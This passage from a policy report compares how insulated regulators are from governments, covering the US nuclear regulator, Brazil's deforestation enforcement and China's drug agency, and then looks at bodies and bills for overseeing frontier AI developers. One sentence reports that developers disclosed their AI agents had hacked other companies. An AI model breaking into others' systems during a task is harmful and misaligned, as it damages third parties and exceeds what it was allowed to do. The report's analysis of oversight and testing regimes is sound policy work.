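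Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its most senior and experienced people. But most of the officials and outsiders the auditors interviewed were not worried about safety or the speed of reviews, and the auditors thought it was too soon to judge the effect on licensing.

Reviews have become faster. In September 2026 the NRC approved construction of a small reactor, the BWRX-300, after 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. Freedom Bunker compares the 14 months with an earlier estimate of 36 and treats the faster review as proof that the NRC didn't need the people who left. One licence is weak evidence for that, and Canada's regulator had approved construction of the same design in 2025, so much of the technical work already existed.

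The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, denies that the agency has lost its autonomy. Acharya (2026) reports in *'Independence does not mean isolation'* that Nieh thinks fast-growing demand for electricity requires regulators to license reactors more quickly. A regulator can reasonably hurry when delay does harm, and some of the NRC's old procedures were slow for no good reason. But since Hanson's dismissal, outsiders can't tell whether a commissioner who agrees with the president does so out of conviction or out of fear of losing the job.

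None of these figures measures compliance. Licence reviews take place before a plant is built, and most American reactors got their licences decades ago. If their owners have begun to postpone repairs because they expect a more lenient NRC, the delays will show up in inspection findings and equipment failures over several years, and only if the remaining inspectors look for them.

### Brazil's environmental agency

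Satellites recorded deforestation in Brazil as enforcement weakened and then recovered. The federal environmental agency, IBAMA, fines people who clear the Amazon rainforest illegally and can confiscate their machines and bar them from using the land. It has little formal independence because it belongs to the environment ministry and the president can replace its head at will. Its inspectors have more protection, since they are career civil servants.

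Jair Bolsonaro became president in January 2019 after campaigning against what he called an industry of fines. In February his environment minister dismissed 21 of IBAMA's 27 state heads in a single day. In April a decree added a conciliation hearing to the process for fines, and cases piled up waiting for one. In April 2020 the government dismissed IBAMA's director of enforcement after his inspectors raided illegal mines on indigenous land. It also put the army in charge of operations against deforestation that year. Researchers at the Federal University of Minas Gerais found that the number of fines paid for destroying vegetation in the Amazon states fell by more than 90 per cent in 2019 and 2020, compared with the previous few years.

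Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office in January 2023 and reversed Bolsonaro's approach. That year, IBAMA issued roughly twice as many fines for forest offences in the Amazon as its annual average under Bolsonaro. The table gives estimates from Brazil's space research institute, INPE, for years that run from August to July.

| Year to July | Amazon forest cleared (thousand km²) | President for most of the year |
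|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 27.8 | Lula |
| 2012 | 4.6 | Rousseff |
| 2018 | 7.5 | Temer |
| 2019 | 10.1 | Bolsonaro |
| 2021 | 13.0 | Bolsonaro |
| 2022 | 11.6 | Bolsonaro |
| 2023 | 9.1 | Lula |
| 2024 | 6.5 | Lula |
| 2025 | 5.8 | Lula |

The area cleared in the Amazon is an unusually good measure of compliance because most clearing there is illegal and landowners can't tamper with the satellite data. It rose by about a third in the year Bolsonaro took office and by almost three quarters within three years. It fell below the 2018 level within two years of the change of government.

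Enforcement was not the only cause. Deforestation had been rising since 2012, when IBAMA still had its old leadership but was losing inspectors, and high prices for beef and soy also encouraged clearing. The economists Juliano Assunção, Clarissa Gandour and Romero Rocha found better evidence that enforcement matters by studying what happens when clouds hide the forest from the satellites that alert IBAMA. In places with more cloud, inspectors got fewer alerts and issued fewer fines, and landowners cleared more forest the following year. They estimate that increasing enforcement by half reduces clearing by about a quarter.

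Compliance in the Amazon therefore seems to depend heavily on current enforcement, as one would expect, because landowners can decide again every dry season whether to clear. IBAMA could recover quickly because its powers, its satellite alerts and many of its career inspectors had survived. Its weak insulation let one president hold it back and the next revive it. But the forest recovers more slowly than the clearing rate can fall. Over the four years to July 2022, people cleared about 15,500 square kilometres more than they would have at the 2018 rate, an area about half the size of Belgium.

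### China's drug regulator

China set up a national drug administration in 1998. Provinces took control of the agency's city and county offices so that local governments could not protect their own drug companies. Li and colleagues note in their study of China's environmental bureaus that the offices were back under local control by 2008.

The arrangement had not prevented corruption at the regulator. Its first head, Zheng Xiaoyu, took bribes from drug companies seeking approvals, and the government executed him in 2007. Centralising the regulator had freed its local offices from mayors' control, but it had also concentrated power in one official whom companies could bribe.

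No one knows whether drug companies complied less after 2008. Serious scandals happened under both systems. In 2006 a company in the north-east used a poisonous industrial solvent in an injection, which killed at least 11 patients. In 2012, four years after the return to local control, state television revealed that manufacturers were making capsules from industrial gelatine contaminated with chromium. Scandals are a poor measure of compliance because the number that come to light depends on who is looking for them. Comparing the two periods would require tests of randomly chosen medicines, done in the same way before and after the change.

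### Should unelected experts decide?

Governments often take back insulation for selfish reasons, but there is also a principled argument for doing it. A safety standard distributes costs and risks among people. If a regulator demands stronger earthquake defences at a reactor, customers pay more for electricity, and other plants may burn more coal while the work is done. Engineers can estimate how many deaths the defences would prevent, but they have no special authority to say how much the public should pay to prevent those deaths. Voters also can't remove an engineer who gets the balance wrong.

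James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, argues in Michigan Public's report that no agency can really be independent, since each must belong to the legislature, the executive or the courts. The OECD paper found that some regulators in the western Balkans and some of the EU's eastern neighbours have so much autonomy that they answer to nobody. Defenders of independent regulators have four main replies.

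The first is to give the regulator a narrow mandate, so that it only applies a standard the legislature has chosen. This works well when the standard is specific, such as a limit on dust from a chimney, but less well when the legislature has avoided the hard choice with a vague phrase. US law, for example, requires "adequate protection" from nuclear hazards, and the NRC has to decide what is adequate. How to regulate small radiation doses is partly a scientific question and partly a choice about how cautious to be when the evidence is weak, so a president has some claim to a say.

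Regulators can also publish their reasons, so that outsiders can separate the engineering from the value judgements and challenge either. This helps only if they do it consistently. The Office for Environmental Protection (2025), which monitors how governments in England and Northern Ireland apply environmental law, found that Northern Irish authorities had published enforcement actions and site assessments inconsistently, and that public scrutiny had suffered.

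Legislative oversight is another safeguard, but it needs staff and attention. More than 30 agencies in Kosovo report only to parliament, and according to the OECD paper, supervision there is largely fictitious because parliament lacks the capacity to do it. The US Congress has auditors and specialist committees, and in May 2026 senators questioned the NRC's commissioners about skipped steps in licensing. They can do this without voting on any licence. The *Slaughter* majority pointed out the risk that members of Congress start to steer the agency themselves.

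Courts can strike down a regulator's decision that goes beyond the law or has no reasons behind it, but they act slowly. The people a standard protects can rarely afford to sue, so judges hear more complaints that a regulator was too strict than that it was too lenient.

These replies only partly answer the objection. They do little to answer it where a statute leaves the regulator to decide how safe is safe enough, and the critics are right that elected politicians should make that decision. But the objection does not justify a minister intervening for one company at one plant. An elected government that wants cheaper reactors can propose a weaker standard and defend it in public. If it can dismiss regulators at will, it can get the same result without changing the standard, which makes it harder for voters to know whom to blame.

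### What has made insulation last

Statutes have been a poor guide to which regulators keep their independence. Commissioners of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, have no written protection against dismissal. Gorsuch notes in his opinion that the agency was still generally independent until 2026, because everyone behaved as if the protection existed. NRC commissioners did have written protection, but one was dismissed anyway.

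A strong reputation and allies who would suffer from a reversal seem to help more. If investors stopped trusting the Federal Reserve, interest rates could rise within hours and the government would immediately pay more to borrow. Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned in *Cook* that even temporary doubt about the bank's independence could cause economic turmoil. Safety regulators rarely have allies like these. The people they protect are scattered, and the damage from weaker inspections may take ten years to appear. Insurers and foreign customers could play a similar role, since they lose money when a plant fails or a product is unsafe, but only if they can see the problem early.

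Money from outside the government's budget protects a regulator only if the government can't block it. The Federal Reserve funds itself and doesn't need Congress to approve its budget. Fees from industry cover most of the NRC's budget, but Congress still decides how much the agency may spend, and the federal hiring freeze applied to it. In Brazil, the Amazon Fund, which Norway and Germany finance, paid for vehicles and helicopters for IBAMA. In 2019, Bolsonaro's government abolished the committees that ran the fund, and the fund approved no new projects until 2023.

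Binding targets may help a regulator's work to continue after political interest fades. The Office for Environmental Protection found that Northern Ireland's targets for protected nature sites, none of them legally binding, had prompted bursts of activity that never lasted long enough to meet them. It recommends putting the targets into law but warns that neither targets nor an independent regulator will achieve much without money and delivery plans.

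Public data made the damage visible while it was happening, although it did not protect IBAMA. In August 2019 Bolsonaro dismissed the head of INPE after accusing the institute of exaggerating deforestation. INPE's staff kept publishing the figures, and anyone could download the satellite images to check the figures. Voters and foreign buyers of Brazilian beef could see that clearing stayed above its 2018 level throughout Bolsonaro's term, and people could judge the next government's promises against that record.

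## Who oversees frontier AI developers now and which ministries they answer to

Most of the bodies that oversee frontier AI developers have little insulation that a government could remove. As of December 2026, the American and British testing bodies belong to departments that promote AI, and neither body can give companies orders. The European Commission's AI Office and South Korea's science ministry have legal powers over developers, but both are also responsible for helping AI companies grow. The officials who enforce American state AI laws don't have that responsibility, but those laws are narrow.

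### The American testing centre

The US body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The body has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

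The centre's 2025 task list gives it a dual mandate. It evaluates whether models could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reports that it must also act as the industry's main contact in government, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and help the US dominate international AI standards. It tests companies' models under voluntary agreements, so developers can refuse testing.

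The centre's directors have not lasted long. Collin Burns left in April 2026, less than a week after he started. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that he had to leave because the White House realised he had worked for the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. If a job at a frontier AI developer can disqualify a candidate, the centre will struggle to find a director who knows how companies build frontier models.

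Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

The centre also has very little money. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Withholding reports does more harm at a body without legal powers, because publishing a bad result is one of the few ways it can put pressure on a company.

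In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information, adds that Lutnick had invited both six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had since been asked to report informally to a White House office.

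Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring it more attention and money. The move would make the centre somewhat less dependent on the Commerce Department and somewhat more dependent on the president.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has a similar legal position and much more capacity. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also runs the government's programme to spread AI through the economy. The department controls its funding and senior appointments. No statute protects the institute, so ministers could close it without parliament's approval.

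Still, the institute has more than 100 technical staff and, according to an Associated Press comparison, a budget of about $80 million a year. Since 2024, several leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. A regulator's engineers may therefore be able to do serious work inside a ministry that promotes the industry they oversee, at least while the minister wants them to. But if the institute finds a dangerous model, it can only warn the company and the government.

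Better-funded testers also have to develop their methods as they go. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. Agents carry out a task in many steps without a person prompting each one, so a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

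### Authorities that can compel developers

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the existing bodies. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, test the models, and order the companies to restrict them or withdraw them from the market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The companies' duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, so it is too early to judge the office by its results.

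The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the AI Act, is part of the European Commission's digital department. The Commission appoints its director, so no one country's technology ministry controls it, and companies can challenge fines at the Court of Justice. But the same department also funds AI research and computing centres and encourages European firms to adopt AI. The Act requires the national authorities that enforce the rest of it to act independently, while the AI Office remains part of the Commission, which sets Europe's AI growth policy.

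South Korea is closer to the textbook case of regulation by a sector ministry. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, makes the Ministry of Science and ICT responsible for both promoting the industry and enforcing safety and transparency duties. The ministry can investigate companies and order them to correct or stop a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. A fine that small would barely affect a frontier AI developer, so it matters little for now whether the ministry is insulated.

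In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only the elected attorney general can sue for violations, which carry penalties of up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. It sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and leaves lawsuits to the attorney general. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315.

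| Body | Who chooses its head | Resources | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre (Commerce Department) | The administration | $10 million a year | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute (technology department) | The department | About $80 million a year, over 100 technical staff | Nothing |
| EU AI Office (Commission's digital department) | The Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025, not all technical | Documents, tests, withdrawal of a model, fines |
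| South Korea's science ministry | The president appoints the minister | A whole ministry, mostly for other work | Corrections, small fines |
| California's attorney general | Voters | A general law office | Penalties through the courts |
| New York's new office (Department of Financial Services) | The governor appoints the department's head | New in 2027 | Reports; penalties through the attorney general |

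The state officials are better insulated from a sector ministry than the other overseers in the table, because none of them has the job of promoting AI. A governor may still worry about losing an industry that pays a lot of tax.

The California and New York laws are weak in that they let each company largely write the standard it has to meet. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It also claims that all three top developers have dropped or sidestepped safety promises over the past two years. If so, a law that holds companies to their published frameworks gives them a reason to promise less.

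It is too early to know whether developers will comply with these laws over the long term. California's law is less than a year old, and the emergency office's first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027.

### The restriction on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a developer without an AI law. The Commerce Department, citing national security, placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls normally govern what companies may supply to foreigners, but according to ARI these effectively restricted the models' deployment. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily.

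Anthropic then negotiated with the government. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fall, who was still running the testing centre, joined the talks about restoring access. Lutnick lifted the restriction after nearly three weeks and said the company had addressed the government's safety concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

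The Commerce Department acted quickly, by the standards of safety regulation, against a leading American company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by comparison, let the Davis-Besse reactor run for months after the commission's staff suspected cracks. Commerce is part of an administration that wants America to dominate AI, so a ministry that promotes an industry can evidently still be harsh with one firm in it.

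But the department was not enforcing a published safety standard for AI models, and the official who imposed the restriction also decided when Anthropic had done enough. Other developers therefore could not look up what to fix to avoid the same treatment. They could reasonably spend money on either better safeguards or better relations with the White House. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration, so outsiders also could not reliably tell how much of the decision was about safety. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme and wants rules that do not leave penalties to "political whims".

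Direct talks with a company are easier to defend as a response to one emergency than as a way to regulate for years, because the results depend on who is secretary and what he thinks of the company. For a single emergency decision, the department could fairly argue that nobody had a settled standard for models this new and that talks were the fastest way to deal with a specific danger.

The White House drafted more general, voluntary standards for new models after an executive order of 2 June on frontier AI and national security. By late July it had shown them to the developers but not to the public. It was also considering a separate regulator.

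Critics of the Commerce Department also point to how it polices exports of AI chips. Its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a big customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the timing alone does not prove that Nvidia influenced the decision. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies.

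### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September 2026, after developers disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other companies, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors to check whether their systems behave as designed, and to try to stop their tools from breaking into other people's systems.

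The accord is voluntary. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Developers can limit an outside evaluator's access or stop using them. A company that breaks the accord risks embarrassment and perhaps the anger of Trump, whose government has already shown it can restrict a model.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a corporate lawyer by background and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

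The force coordinates and advises. It is due to consult a wide range of groups, including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role, so the report is due around the start of February 2027. The force is also expected to examine how the government learns about AI-related hacks and other incidents, and what agencies could do about them with their existing powers. Any order to a developer would presumably come from one of those agencies.

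Clayton's appointment moves AI policy some way from the Commerce Department, since he is an intelligence director rather than a minister for industry. But Trump told the force to ensure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", which gives it a promotional goal as well. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, worries that treating model safety as a national security matter will lead to more secrecy and less attention to consumers' rights. Secrecy may be reasonable for the details of a weapons test, but it is harder to justify for the reasons a company is or isn't allowed to release a product.

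### What the FRONTIER Act would set up

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives, would replace bargaining with a legal procedure. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to write the detailed rules, and it would give bigger developers more duties. Each group in the table would also have the duties of the groups above it.

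| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, get a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Retain a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months |

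The verifiers would be *independent verification organisations*, private auditors that the under secretary licenses. They would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The remaining risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it.

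Read literally, this test would let a company take a very large risk with a very useful model. A model expected to bring $200 billion in benefits and $100 billion in catastrophic losses would pass. Congress would leave the hardest question, how safe a model must be, to verifiers and to an official in the department that promotes American business.

A developer would hire its own verifier, much as plants in Gujarat hired the auditors who under-reported their pollution. The bill has better safeguards than Gujarat's old rules. Applicants for a licence must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and a verifier can lose its licence if the models it approved turn out to be too dangerous. The under secretary could also order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings, if the office has staff who can judge the quality of an assessment.

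Very large developers that break the verification rules would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year could cost $365 million. That is over a fifth of average yearly revenue for a company just above the $5 billion threshold, but less than 1 per cent for one that earns $50 billion a year. The US attorney general could sue. State attorneys general who opt in to the scheme could also sue, unless the federal government has already sued over the same violation. State enforcement gives some protection if the federal administration is lenient.

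### The power to suspend a model

The bill's strongest power belongs to the commerce secretary alone. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend its development, its release or the developer's own use of it. The procedure would work like this:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement of the danger. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
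2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must then rule within 30 days of the request, and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. To keep the model suspended, the secretary must issue a final order with written reasons before the provisional one lapses. It lasts 90 days, and renewing it takes a fresh finding.
4. The company can challenge the final order before a federal court in Washington.

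A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for 45 days before a court could hear any objection except a constitutional one, and for up to 135 days before the secretary had to renew the order. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

The bill's procedure would be a large improvement on what happened in June. The secretary would have to tell the company what the danger is and what would end the order, send each order to Congress within three days, and publish the final orders. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might still avoid the procedure by giving another reason, such as ordinary export policy, and the courts would have to decide what the real reason was.

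The procedure protects companies from arbitrary orders much better than it protects the regulator from the ministry. The secretary must consult the under secretary but does not need the under secretary's agreement. So if the experts find that a model is dangerous but the secretary does not want to upset its developer, the experts can't suspend the model themselves. A verifier that finds an imminent danger must refer it within 72 hours to the secretary, who may decide not to act.

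### An office without a budget

The bill creates the under secretary's post in one line of its definitions, which says only that the secretary makes the appointment. Other under secretaries of commerce need Senate confirmation. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* (2026) points out that the bill provides no funding and no special authority to hire experts, and allows only very limited fees. The under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules.

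The sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, gave similar work to the existing testing centre. It authorised $100 million a year for three years, ten times what the centre gets now, and let it pay technical experts above the usual federal scale. In the illustration of a firm deciding whether to comply, money and staff mainly affected the chance of getting caught, and the new version drops most of the provisions that would have raised that chance. Congress could still add the money in a separate spending bill.

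The under secretary would have no fixed term or protection against dismissal either. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, courts might strike down such protection, so the lack of a budget matters more.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. As it stands, the bill gives the secretary one very drastic power, and officials tend to hesitate to use such a power against a large company.

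According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, a provision aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. That would replace several enforcers who do not answer to the Commerce Department with one who does. A single national standard would spare companies from following different rules in each state, and a well-funded federal office could check far more than a state attorney general can. Without that funding, modest state enforcement might be replaced by very little federal enforcement.

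### The bill's chances in Congress

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action by 9 September. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote on a combined AI package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and must be reintroduced.

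The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes, according to Politico reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also require companies to report more incidents, and to disclose and audit their use of AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Keeping the stricter state laws would leave the independent enforcers in place, so a weak Commerce Department would do less damage.

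Some other members want companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which ideas could become law or on whether federal rules should override state ones.

Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. That is enough to hold hearings and demand documents, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, so a law probably needs either his agreement or the votes of many Republicans.

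Democrats disagree about which committee should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, has not ruled out a special panel, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because they want their own committees to handle AI.

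## Designs for an insulated regulator of frontier AI developers

The main American proposals for regulating frontier AI developers follow four designs: a stronger government testing centre, a new agency outside the Commerce Department, an industry body under government supervision, and licensed private verifiers. They differ mainly in who employs the model testers and who can overrule them. None has been used to enforce safety standards on these companies, so any judgement of how they would work has to be inferred from other industries.

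### A stronger government testing centre

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving the Commerce Department's AI testing centre a permanent legal basis and enough money to evaluate the most capable models. Once the centre had the staff and equipment, developers would have to submit those models to it before release. The best argument for this design is that the government already has classified intelligence, experts in biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computers, which no private company can replicate. Building on an existing body should also be quicker than starting a new one.

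The plan comes from OpenAI, one of the companies the centre would test, and gives the centre little power. The centre could recommend fixes but couldn't block a release. If it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as the plan, points out that the requirement would bind companies only as far as the centre could keep pace with their releases. A commerce secretary who wanted fewer delays could leave posts unfilled, without interfering in any particular test. Khan adds that Anthropic has proposed a stricter version, modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a release.

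ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* also proposes giving the government real power over developers. A regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks and could never lower the level of safety those standards require. Government examiners would test models, and a standing team would inspect each company's practices, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest banks. In an emergency, named senior officials could halt a model for 72 hours, and would have to go to court within that time to extend the order. The rules would cover only companies that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

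ARI leaves open whether the Commerce Department or several agencies should do this work. Its plan would therefore create a strong regulator but not guarantee it any independence from a ministry that promotes AI.

### A new agency outside the technology ministry

Congress could instead create an agency outside the Commerce Department, with its own board and budget. Its leaders would not work for an official whose success depends on the growth of AI companies. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority shows that such an agency can keep making expensive decisions against the government's wishes. The new agency could also be fairly small, because it would have only about five frontier developers to watch. Khan thinks that, at this scale, government assessment might be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

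Few detailed designs exist for an insulated regulator of frontier AI developers. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, calls a new agency "the cleanest slate" but thinks it is the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up. He accepts that Congress could in theory let the agency pay specialists outside the usual federal scale, charge the industry for its costs, and skip the slow public consultation that federal rules normally require, but argues that in practice Congress has never given a government regulator these features. His claim is too strong on pay and funding, because American bank regulators set their own pay scales and charge banks for supervision, although none of their staff earn as much as an AI company's best engineers.

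*Trump v. Slaughter* is a more serious obstacle, because the president could probably dismiss the new agency's leaders at will. The agency would be insulated from the commerce secretary but not from the White House. This design is more promising outside the United States, in countries whose courts allow laws protecting agency leaders from dismissal during their terms. There, the agency could be insulated from both the sector minister and the head of government.

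### An industry body under government supervision

A *supervised self-regulatory organisation* is an industry-funded private body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress has used similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

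Google proposed such a body for AI in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, followed with his own version in July. Under his plan, as described in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Claims Journal, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. At that point it was unclear who would fund the regulator or what the SEC would do.

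Supporters argue that developers understand the technology best and can write rules faster than a government agency. Developers also want someone to scrutinise their rivals. Thomas adds that work could start before Congress acts, because the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers.

Thomas's version is the most detailed. All American frontier developers would have to join and would elect some of the governors, but independent governors would outnumber industry's by two or three, much as they do on FINRA's board, where the split is 12 to 10. The body's staff would draft rules and audit developers, and a model would have to pass safety tests before anyone used it, even inside the company. The supervisor could ask for a rule on a subject by a deadline and write one itself if the body's response was inadequate. He would build this supervisor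 from the testing centre and keep it in the Commerce Department. He admits that the department leans towards industry, but expects any supervisor to follow the party in power now that the president can dismiss its head.

### Licensed private verifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one of them and submit to yearly audits. In return, nobody could sue it for harm that users caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

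Ball argues that without such a system, judges and juries with no expertise will set the first AI safety standards in whichever cases reach them. A single government regulator would also have to guess which methods work, while competing verifiers could try different ones, including using AI to check AI.

Competition for clients could also reward the most lenient verifier. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent verifier's licence, which would strip all its clients of their legal protection. Each developer would then have a reason to avoid a verifier that goes easy on others. But this remedy may be too drastic for such a small industry. If five developers shared two verifiers, revoking one licence could expose two or three of the world's leading AI companies to lawsuits on the same day, so the commission would probably hesitate. Developers also have little reason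 to join if courts rarely hold them liable for misuse, because the legal protection would then be worth little.

Later versions rely less on developers volunteering. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier. ARI would begin with government examiners alone and add private verifiers only in fields where enough qualified ones exist. Each developer would then face one examination by the government and one by a verifier of its choice. If the market for verifiers matured, the regulator would assign a second verifier in place of most government examinations. A marked difference between two examinations would trigger a review, a check similar to the repeat measurements that exposed false readings in Gujarat.

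The table compares OpenAI's and ARI's plans for a government testing body, a new American agency, Thomas's industry body and Ball's verifiers.

| | Government testing body | New agency | Industry body | Private verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the leaders | The administration | The president | Only its own board | Each verifier's owners or board |
| Who pays | Mainly Congress | Congress or an industry fee | A levy on computing power | Presumably the developers they certify |
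| Specialist pay | Special federal scales | Whatever Congress allows | About $1 million a year | Market rates |
| Access to models | Compulsory | Whatever the statute grants | Compulsory, from training onwards | A condition of certification |
| Sanctions | None over releases (OpenAI); penalties and halts (ARI) | Whatever the statute grants | Extra tests and monitoring; the supervisor can fine or suspend | Loss of protection from lawsuits |
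| How a few firms could capture it | Through ministers who want growth | Through the White House and Congress | Through votes on who joins the board | By threatening to hire someone else |

### Can a private board be more independent than an agency?

Thomas argues that a private board can have the independence that American agencies have lost. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them, so the president could not dismiss a member for insisting on a test.

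The courts might not fully accept this. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American company auditors, is also a non-profit corporation. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down its members' protection from dismissal, in a case where both sides accepted that the Board was part of the government. Thomas's board is further from the government, because its supervisor could only veto candidates, whereas the SEC appointed the Accounting Board's members. But the first independent members of Thomas's board would have to be named in the statute or chosen by a committee that included the supervisor and political representatives. A president who wanted to remove them could argue that they were in effect government officers.

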